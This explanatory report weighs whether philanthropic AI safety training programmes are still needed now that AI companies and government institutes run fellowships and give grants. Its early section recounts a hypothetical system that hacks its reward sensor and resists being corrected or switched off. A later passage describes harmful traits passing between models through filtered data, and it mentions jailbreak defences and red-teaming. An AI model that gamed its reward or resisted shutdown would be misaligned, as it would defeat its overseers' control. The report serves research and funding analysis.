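# Philanthropic AI safety field-building after the growth of company and government programmes

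## What is AI safety field-building, and why did philanthropists pay for it?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through behaviour its makers didn't intend or through misuse. AI safety field-building is work that increases the number, skill or organisation of the people doing that research. Field-builders teach courses, run fellowships and find supervisors for students, but leave the experiments to others. For most of the field's history, foundations and private donors paid for this work. Now the frontier companies (those that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) run large paid fellowships, and government institutes (state bodies that test advanced AI or research its safety) hire researchers and fund grants. Donors therefore have reason to ask whether recruitment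 and training still need their money.

Field-building recruits people to work on problems like one Holden Karnofsky described in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His example was a system that learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In an Atari game the reward is the score, and maximising it produces very good play. Outside the game, a capable enough system could get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then stopping anyone from undoing the change or switching the system off. This would satisfy the formal goal perfectly, but it isn't what anybody wanted. The problem might never appear in testing, because a system needs some sophistication and a lot of real-world data to find the trick. Technical safety researchers try to design systems that avoid such failures. Others in the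 field work on strategy and policy, such as what governments should do if several companies are racing each other.

Definitions of field-building vary in breadth. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* includes anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" the field as an intellectual community. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Bridgespan's *Field building on multiple timescales*, written for philanthropists in general, lists six things a funder can build: a knowledge base, actors, a shared agenda, infrastructure, resources and public-sector systems. Recruitment and training mostly supply the actors, but they can also shape the agenda, since people tend to keep working on what they first learned.

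### From first course to job

A software engineer who has read about these risks and wants to change careers might begin with an online course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that started in 2022. The course introduces the main arguments and problems, and lets her find out without much commitment whether the subject interests her. To build technical skill, she could then take ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, an intensive course in the machine-learning engineering that safety research requires. Or she could join AI Safety Camp, where small teams work together on a research project, usually part-time and online.

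By then she needs some research to show, because the later fellowships are selective. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the host says that MATS applicants in practice need some tangible research output. MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers. Its summer 2026 programme offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. It also provided housing, meals, travel and a research manager. About three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the similar *Astra Fellowship*, which lasts three to six months, provides about $15,000 a month for computing, and helps fellows find a job or start an organisation.

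If all goes well, our engineer gets a job at a company, a government institute or a non-profit research group. Few people follow every step, and some go straight to the fellowship because they already have a doctorate or a paper. The field is still small. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, drawing on a 2025 growth study, puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom 600 do technical work.

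AI Safety Camp, BlueDot, ARENA, MATS and Astra are all philanthropic programmes, meaning that foundations or private donors pay for most of the recruitment or training. An employer programme is a fellowship, residency or training scheme that an AI company or a government institute runs and pays for. A programme is independent if no AI company or government chooses its participants and topics, whoever pays for it. Mentors in an independent programme may still work for a company or government. MATS and Astra, for example, both draw mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a company researcher may supervise an engineer whose stipend comes from a donor.

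### The donors

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. An early grant in this area was $1.2 million in August 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then running a competition for research grants on AI safety (Longterm Wiki, *Future of Life Institute*). An outside tally cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the organisation's spending on AI safety between 2017 and 2024 at about $336 million, some 12% of its giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant-seekers, estimates $400 million for 2025 alone.

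Coefficient Giving (2025) slightly overstates its role when it says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Karnofsky's own 2016 post mentions several organisations already at work, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and names Elon Musk as the majority funder of the Future of Life Institute's competition. But those organisations were few, and Karnofsky thought some could use substantially more money.

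The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It is mainly a process for deciding on grants. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, the donor decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software uses both to calculate recommended grants. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the total since 2019 at over $152 million.

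The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, specialised in small grants to individuals. These grants could support a person between a course and a job. In its report *May 2021* (2021), the fund said it had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and had just made 27 grants worth $1.65 million in about five months. Its grantmaking then grew quickly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* names a Transformative AI Fund as its replacement.

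Most grants in these totals go to research and policy groups rather than to recruitment and training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $289,000 for MATS and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, together less than 1.5% of the $34.33 million recommended. The funders' totals also can't simply be added up, because funders give to one another. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund was applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million to fill a gap.

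### Why donors came first

In 2016, there were very few places to work on AI safety. Karnofsky found only a few organisations focused on reducing AI risks, most of them connected to effective altruism, and he saw little overlap between their staff and people with real experience of mainstream AI research. Some private labs had expressed informal interest. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and most of its later rivals did not exist.

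A university career was not much easier. Karnofsky thought the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little cultural or institutional incentive to engage with these risks. The lack of engagement came mostly from inattention. He and his colleagues sought out AI researchers they did not know well, especially sceptics, and had 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few likely sceptics declined to talk. Most of the people they spoke to were broadly supportive but had never spent much time on the subject.

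The following year Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* why interest alone would not create a field. For technical work, Dewey argued that universities already had people with the right skills but faced a chicken-and-egg problem: students need professors who can host them, professors need students who care about the problem, and both need workshops where they can meet and agree on what is worth studying. An outside funder can pay for all of these at once, and Open Philanthropy tried to. It made large grants to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, held a workshop for its grantees, and planned a fellowship for doctoral students. For strategy and policy, Dewey wrote that no academic discipline housed people with the right mix of knowledge, and that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how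 to build this field".

No one else was about to pay for field-building. Karnofsky knew of interested government funders, but they appeared to be heavily constrained, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI. Dewey had thought a year of publicity about AI might bring in many other donors, but it had not. The British government did not set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute until 2023.

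These are funders explaining their own grants, and calling a cause neglected also helps justify their decision to fund it. Dewey mentions that safety teams at two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, had by 2017 published joint research on training AI systems from human ratings of their behaviour. But labs could then receive philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy had just made a grant to OpenAI, and Dewey called it an active partnership. No employer offered newcomers a training scheme on anything like the present scale.

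Neglect alone did not justify funding, since a neglected field may also be hopeless. Karnofsky admitted that he could find few grants ready to make and that staff time was scarcer than money. He thought philanthropy suited this situation because a foundation can support people for years before they produce anything useful. Even if the first research projects failed, more people would understand the problem afterwards. So his plans included "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and other programmes to train people who knew both machine learning and the risks.

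This had some historical support. In *New Report on Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at eight young fields and movements, including bioethics, American geriatrics, cryonics and the conservative legal movement. He found that the obvious methods (fellowships, courses, workshops, professorships) had often worked, but case studies like these can't show how often such methods fail. He also found that fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate building and how much from outside events, so a field's growth is not necessarily evidence that deliberate building worked.

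According to Dewey's account of the strategy, Open Philanthropy wanted to judge its methods by how the field grew in quality and size, because nobody can rerun the long-term future to see which grants helped. He granted that growth might not be the right goal, but said it could at least be measured. However, a headcount doesn't distinguish between recruits trained by foundations and those trained by companies, and this limitation has become more important with time.

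### The case against paying now

One of Karnofsky's reservations in 2016 was that well-funded labs and interested researchers might "end up pursuing essentially all relevant angles" and make Open Philanthropy's plans superfluous. The current version of this argument is that a donor's money makes less difference once employers recruit and train people themselves.

The claim is about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with a programme and what would have happened without it. A programme is pivotal if that difference is large for the money or effort it takes. As an invented example, suppose a donor pays $2 million for a fellowship of 40 people, 30 of whom would otherwise have stayed in ordinary software jobs. The donor has added 30 researchers to the field at about $67,000 each. Now suppose that employers start their own programmes, which would have taken 24 of those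 30. The donor has then added only six researchers, at about $333,000 each. This is true even if the fellowship is better than ever and every graduate finds an excellent job, because most of its graduates would have entered the field anyway.

The claim is stronger than this arithmetic suggests. An employer can offer a salary, access to its own models and a direct route to a permanent post, so it may attract the applicants a donor most wants to reach. Visible jobs also draw people in without a recruiter, and some of them will train themselves. The reasons for funding field-building in 2016 have all weakened too, because employers now hire, universities have safety groups, and companies and governments run programmes. A donor who still funds field-building because it was once a bargain is relying on conditions that have changed, and could spend the money on research or policy instead.

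All this concerns the entry effect, the value a programme adds by bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. The main counterargument is that programmes also have a direction effect, the value they add by changing what people work on. An independent programme may lead a researcher to a research agenda (a connected set of questions and methods) that no employer would have chosen, even if she would have entered the field anyway. One reason to expect gaps in employers' agendas, according to Coefficient Giving, is that competing companies benefit quickly from more capable AI, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people.

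## How much recruiting and training do frontier companies now do?

A company fellowship can replace a donor-funded one only if it has room for the people the donor would have funded. There was very little room at the start of 2025, when Anthropic was taking applications for a pilot of 10 to 15 fellows. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's programme, and OpenAI had opened a fellowship with the same weekly pay.

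### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The programme formalised Anthropic researchers' existing work with outside collaborators, which had produced about a dozen finished projects in the year before the launch. Anthropic thought many other engineers and researchers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. The pilot mainly targeted mid-career technical professionals and would match each fellow with an Anthropic mentor for six months. Anthropic hoped every fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author.

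The programme now lasts four months and runs several times a year. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. According to Anthropic's job description for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, they must be able to program fluently in Python and work full-time. They must also live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme and already have the right to work there, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. Constellation, the Berkeley centre that runs the Astra Fellowship, manages the applications, which include a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. Relevant work history and a strong technical background improve an applicant's chances, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026).

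Anthropic's researchers then pitch project ideas to the new fellows. Each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor who proposed it. The project must be empirical and fit Anthropic's research priorities. Fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely, and mostly use openly available models and paid interfaces open to any customer. Anthropic pays them $3,850 a week and allows about $15,000 a month for computing. By the end, they should have produced something public, usually a paper.

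In one project from the programme, fellows studied what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only if both models had started from the same base model. Other projects have been more directly useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples, and the company made it a key part of the protections on its own models.

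Anthropic reports that over 65% of its 200-plus fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later worked full-time on safety at the company. Its earlier figures, for the first cohort, were higher, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% joining full-time. Those figures survive in a repost, Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*.

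These figures are weak evidence of a decline. Recent fellows have had less time to publish. The hiring figures also mix hires with offers. In the job description for the 2026 cohorts, "over 40%" is the share of fellows who received a full-time offer, and some of them may have turned it down. Rumage gives a range of 25 to 50% for offers. Hiring can also grow substantially while the rate falls, since 40% of a 15-person pilot would be six people and 35% of 200 would be 70. The exact number depends on how many of the 200 have finished.

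Seventy hires would mean fewer than 70 additional safety researchers, because some of these people would have reached Anthropic through MATS or an ordinary job application. The published rates have no comparison group, so they can't be used to estimate how many. The rates do show that the fellowship recruits people for Anthropic as well as training them, and the job description asks for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but it gives no number.

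The 200 may not all have trained in safety, either. A careers notice for engineering students (USC Viterbi, 2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by reward), and economics and policy. Work on the systems and reinforcement-learning tracks could just as easily make models more capable as safer. Anthropic doesn't break down its total by track.

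Some newer Anthropic fellowships are even further from safety field-building. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, and offers $100,000 to $167,000 over four months. It mentions AI safety among other subjects, but the main task is to evaluate and improve the reasoning of Claude, the company's model. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes a parallel scheme for scientists and engineers with the same pay, which follows a pilot with more than 20 fellows. These schemes don't add safety researchers, and may even draw some away, because a philosopher who could do useful safety work can now earn much more by improving Claude.

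The Anthropic Residency belongs in the count. It is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with or without a background in machine learning, who want to move into work on making AI safe and beneficial. Residents spend between six weeks and six months on problems outlined by Anthropic researchers, with time set aside for study. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applications for the current round close on 22 November 2026, so it has no results yet.

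### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. The first cohort runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. It welcomes applicants from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science. Each fellow has an OpenAI mentor and should finish with a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

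The terms of OpenAI's fellowship closely resemble Anthropic's. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows can work at Constellation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). So the organisation behind one of the main philanthropic fellowships also hosts fellows for two frontier companies. The companies have provided money and mentors but haven't had to build all of the infrastructure themselves.

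OpenAI gives its fellows credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems, which weakens one of the expected advantages of an employer programme. Fellows at either company get advice from people who work on frontier models every day, but they do most of their experiments with tools that outsiders could also obtain. The route into a permanent job would be harder for a philanthropic programme to copy.

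The restriction has also drawn criticism from TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, which argues that the scheme keeps outside researchers at a distance from the company and does nothing to restore the in-house safety teams that OpenAI had disbanded. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's own safety work, but it doesn't show that the fellowship is poor training. It is still unclear how much training the fellowship provides, because OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of places and the cohort, if it started on schedule, is less than a month into its work.

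Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a wider trend among large developers, including Google and its DeepMind unit, towards funding outside research through fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships. Such funding counts as help with training, as does the mentoring by Google DeepMind's staff at MATS and Astra, but neither provides a figure to compare with Anthropic's 200.

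### What one fellow costs

The published rates allow a rough estimate of what a company spends on each fellow. Rumage calculates that Anthropic's stipend comes to a little over $65,000 for the four months. Computing power at $15,000 a month adds $60,000, for a total of about $125,000. The totals and weekly figures below come from the same kind of arithmetic, and no programme has confirmed them. The Astra figures use the five-month length and $8,400 monthly stipend given in the effective altruism movement's listing for the *Astra Fellowship*.

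| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing | Total | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $65,000 | $60,000 | $125,000 | $7,400 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 21 weeks | $81,000 | up to $72,000 | up to $153,000 | up to $7,300 |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $42,000 | $75,000 | $117,000 | $5,400 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 | $2,250 |

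Anthropic therefore spends a little over three times as much per week on each fellow as MATS does. The true gap is smaller because the MATS total leaves out benefits in kind, including a substantial one, a summer's housing in Berkeley. But the companies' totals also leave out office space and the time of very well-paid mentors. Astra's computing budget equals Anthropic's, so donors can evidently match the companies on computing. They haven't matched them on pay, since Astra's stipend is about $1,900 a week, half of what either company offers.

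If each of Anthropic's 200 fellows cost $125,000, the company would have spent about $25 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the pilot was longer and the terms may differ between tracks. Even so, it is about twice the total that the Long-Term Future Fund granted between January 2022 and April 2023.

### How many safety researchers do the companies employ?

Two hundred fellows is a large number for a field estimated at 1,100 full-time equivalents. The EA Crux Project takes that estimate from a growth study published in September 2025. The study's author had estimated 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical work and 100 in policy, governance and similar work. The 2025 estimates were 600 and 500. The author searched for safety organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an automated research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each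 worked on safety.

This method puts Anthropic's technical safety staff in 2025 at 40, Google DeepMind's at 30 and OpenAI's at 15. The total of 85 is about 14% of the 620 technical staff in the dataset. The governance list includes ten staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but omits Anthropic.

Several readers challenged the numbers. One, from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out that the study only measures employment at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. It misses academics who work on safety without using the label, and Chinese groups in particular. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, but the study counted ten. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the study had overcounted there. It listed 25 people, but perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work dealt with the risks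 in question. The reader also saw no reason to include one frontier company's governance staff but not the others'.

The author accepted much of this and agreed that the total is a proxy for the size of the field. There are also errors that nobody raised. For example, Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice in the technical table, once with ten staff and once with 40. Most of the critics thought the omissions outweighed the overcounting, so 1,100 is probably too low. The growth since 2022 is also less certain than it looks, because a more thorough search finds more organisations even if the field has not grown.

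A later count is far higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) reports 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. According to the full text, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the companies declined to provide figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff who did safety-related work.

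The growth study counted 40 safety staff at Anthropic and Glass.ai counted 119, about six months apart. Some of the difference may come from hiring, but most of it probably comes from whom each counted. The study covered people working on the risks of advanced AI. Glass.ai also included people who keep AI tools secure or prevent them from harming users' mental health. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it counted staff with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", people who hunt for security flaws in return for bounties, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. A company's fellowship programme can therefore raise the count of its safety staff before any fellow is hired permanently.

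OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". The company has an interest in a higher number, but its hiring of former fellows gives the objection some support. If around 70 former fellows have taken safety jobs at Anthropic, they alone outnumber the 40 staff in the growth study and come to more than half of Glass.ai's 119, though some of them will have joined after March 2026. Either both counts missed many people, or the fellowship has become one of the main ways Anthropic staffs its safety teams, or both.

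### Publications and job adverts

Besides headcounts, publications can also be used to estimate how much of a company's effort goes into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) draws on 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The author used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

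The safety share was rising at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at Google DeepMind, where much of the output concerned applications and capabilities. It had fallen steadily at Anthropic. This surprised the author, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023.

The data support that conclusion only weakly. The author concedes that a blog post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in an index of papers. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more, which would lower the safety share even if the safety teams were as busy as before. Anthropic also lists its fellows' projects on a separate Alignment Science Blog. If the author collected posts only from the company's main blog, the analysis missed much of the work most relevant to a study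 of training.

Job adverts are more recent evidence, but they show only which roles companies are trying to fill. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the companies' open roles in early March 2026. Research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work had become the largest category at both, rising within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

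These percentages cover all research, so safety's share must be smaller. They also describe the jobs a company wants to fill, which may be quite unlike the jobs its staff already do. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Anthropic also recruits its fellows through job adverts, and a single listing may fill dozens of places. A percentage is also a poor guide to the number of places open to newcomers, which determines how many people a donor's programme would have lost to an employer anyway. A company that doubles in size can hire more safety researchers every year even as they shrink as a fraction of its staff.

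## How much do government institutes and universities now recruit, train and fund?

Governments mostly employ researchers and fund research elsewhere, leaving the training of newcomers to universities and donors. Only public training competes directly with philanthropic programmes, because it may take the same people. Government jobs usually go to people who already have the skills, although they can also give others a reason to acquire them. A research grant brings in newcomers only if the professor who wins it spends the money on students.

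### Working for the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before and after their release and researches ways to make them safer. In May 2024 it reported a technical team of just over 30. Its *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of about 100 employees, but this may include only technical staff. By either count, the institute is about as large as the safety teams of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined in the 2025 growth study, which found 85 technical staff at the three companies but probably undercounted them.

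The institute has not added 100 people to the field, however, because some of its recruits already worked in AI safety. It hires from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and some of its senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other staff are at the start of their careers. The New York Times interviewed Xander Davies, a 25-year-old who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. He now leads a red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

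The institute has £66 million a year to spend. In October 2025 the government allocated it £240 million for the four financial years to 2029/30, or £60 million a year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no period. If the government spreads all of it over the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year.

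Some of the £120 million may not be new. Added to the earlier £240 million, it makes £360 million, the amount of government backing that The New York Times reported in May, five months before the Budget. The match could be a coincidence, because the newspaper didn't say what period its figure covered either, and its total may include spending since 2023. The Treasury also did not say that any of the money would go to grants or training.

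The AI Security Institute pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, across five levels listed in its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. At the top level, nearly half the salary is a "technical allowance" added to a civil-service base of £74,605. An Anthropic fellow's stipend of $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000 over a full year, slightly more than the top of the institute's scale (about $195,000) and more than twice the bottom. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year at the top level, and offers lasting employment, while the fellowship ends after four months. But many of its staff have turned down far larger salaries at AI companies, so it relies on people who want to work for the public.

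Technical applicants to the AI Security Institute send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and go through two to four interviews. According to its *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, so the institute can recruit some people whom the fellowship excludes. However, some of the institute's roles need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the August advert asks for five. A recent immigrant could therefore get a visa but be ineligible for some of the jobs.

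The institute advertises no fellowship, residency or course for newcomers on that page. It offers five days off and an annual stipend for learning, but only to its staff. The October 2026 package does include a centre in Manchester where the National Cyber Security Centre will train government experts in AI and cyber security. That may help a few people into AI security work, but it is not a general route into safety research.

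For now, the institute depends on skills people learn elsewhere. A software engineer changing careers might take ARENA's course, spend a summer at MATS and then join the institute. The government would pay her salary, but donors would have paid for most of her training. The institute's growth has given graduates of these programmes another place to work, but it hasn't replaced the programmes.

### Grants for research elsewhere

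The AI Security Institute has run three main grant schemes. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the government announced up to £8.5 million for safety research, reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. This led to one of the three schemes, the Systemic Safety Grants, which fund research on how hospitals, financial markets and other essential services can withstand AI failures. In April 2025, the institute announced the first 20 awards in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. They were worth up to £200,000 each, so the first batch came to at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million.

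The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Universities and non-profits worldwide could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money. A philanthropist would apply the same test, but an official can't easily check whether a proposal meets it, and every applicant has a reason to say it does.

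The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit with little in the bank may not be able to, and might need a donor's help before accepting the government's grant.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, in fields from learning theory to economics. The institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million and took applications until 10 September. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the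 institute announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the total for its first round at over £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The total is about $36 million, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 and about 9% of what Coefficient Giving is estimated to have spent on AI safety that year. The Alignment Project is therefore a substantial new funder, but it could not replace the largest donor.

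The UK government's £27 million fund may not offer grants regularly either. In February the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, according to the project's website. This may be because the money has run out. In February the government described the £27 million as the amount available through the fund, but the website now lists it as the amount awarded in the first round. If the website is right, nothing was left for a second. The institute still expects to run other academic grant schemes.

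Foundations could fund some of the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out, without having to search for applicants. The teams have detailed plans that government researchers helped to improve, and they may now have no other funder. Some will have lost because their proposals were weak, but others may have fallen just below a cut-off that depended on the budget.

### Whether these grants bring in newcomers

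The institute wanted people from other fields to apply. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official notice for the first round, welcomed applicants who were only beginning to explore alignment. One of the institute's alignment researchers can also help recipients shape their projects and discuss ideas with them. This support is a form of training for established economists or mathematicians, and it may work better for them than a course aimed at software engineers.

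Applicants to the Alignment Project had to come through a university, a non-profit or a company. The government is paying for research projects, so an engineer who has left her job to study AI safety has to persuade one of them to employ her. She cannot ask for six months' living costs, as she once could from the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund's grants averaged about $37,000 in 2022 and early 2023. The Alignment Project's smallest grant is about $67,000, and its average is around 16 times the fund's.

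She may well succeed, because a grant of £450,000 can pay for several years of junior researchers' time. If each of the 60 projects hired two people who had never worked on AI safety, the Alignment Project would have brought in 120 newcomers, more than half the number who have been through Anthropic's fellowship. It would have brought in far fewer if the professors mostly paid existing staff to work on a new question. The institute's announcement gives the number of projects but not how many people work on them, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range.

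### Who pays for the Alignment Project

A government institute runs the Alignment Project, but much of the money comes from elsewhere. Its public funders include UK AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research in Britain. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also contributes. The corporate backers are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The remaining funders are a mix of philanthropies and private investors: Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

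OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million added to the fund after its launch. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It isn't clear whether the totals include these credits. Without a full breakdown, nobody outside the coalition can work out how much of the £27 million is taxpayers' money.

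Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution will affect how many vetted teams receive support, but not which projects win. If so, at the average grant size, OpenAI paid for about 12 projects that the institute would otherwise have had to reject. Five of the advisory board's seven members are academics, one runs the non-profit Redwood Research and one is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The companies therefore have some presence, but the institute oversees the selection. The Alignment Project is not an independent programme, even where a philanthropist pays, because a government body chooses what to fund.

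The mixture of funders makes it hard to say whether the Alignment Project has crowded out philanthropy, meaning that it has reduced other funders' spending or the effect of that spending. If Schmidt Sciences would have given the same money to safety researchers anyway, its contribution added nothing to the total, although the institute may have chosen better or worse projects. If matching money from governments and companies persuaded it to give more, the project increased philanthropic funding. Different funders in the coalition may have responded differently. A donor that saw £27 million in grants, assumed it was all government money and cut its own giving by that amount would be making a mistake, since some of the money came from philanthropy.

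### Other governments

Britain is a poor guide to what other governments spend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times, against roughly $88 million for UK AISI. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes similar to the British one, though Australia's opened only this year. The number of safety researchers employed by governments therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the British staff by the number of countries, which would give close to a thousand.

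The Canadian and Australian institutes also fund research by paying into the Alignment Project. Their money can therefore support a team in Britain or the United States. Three governments may each announce the same grant, so adding up national programmes could count it three times.

Governments also recruit from one another's countries. UK AISI's April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provided for transfers of expert staff, and the next month it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more people there. This helps the institutes find scarce skills quickly but does less to increase the number of people who have them.

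### Universities

Universities are the public bodies that could most plausibly replace philanthropic training, since they already teach and supervise people. A doctoral student spends several years on research under a professor's guidance, compared with 12 weeks at MATS. The stipend usually comes from the university, a public research funder or the professor's grants. A student who can write a thesis on AI safety with ordinary state funding does not need philanthropic support.

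How many can do so depends on how many professors are able and willing to supervise them. The growth study can't settle this because it missed some academics.

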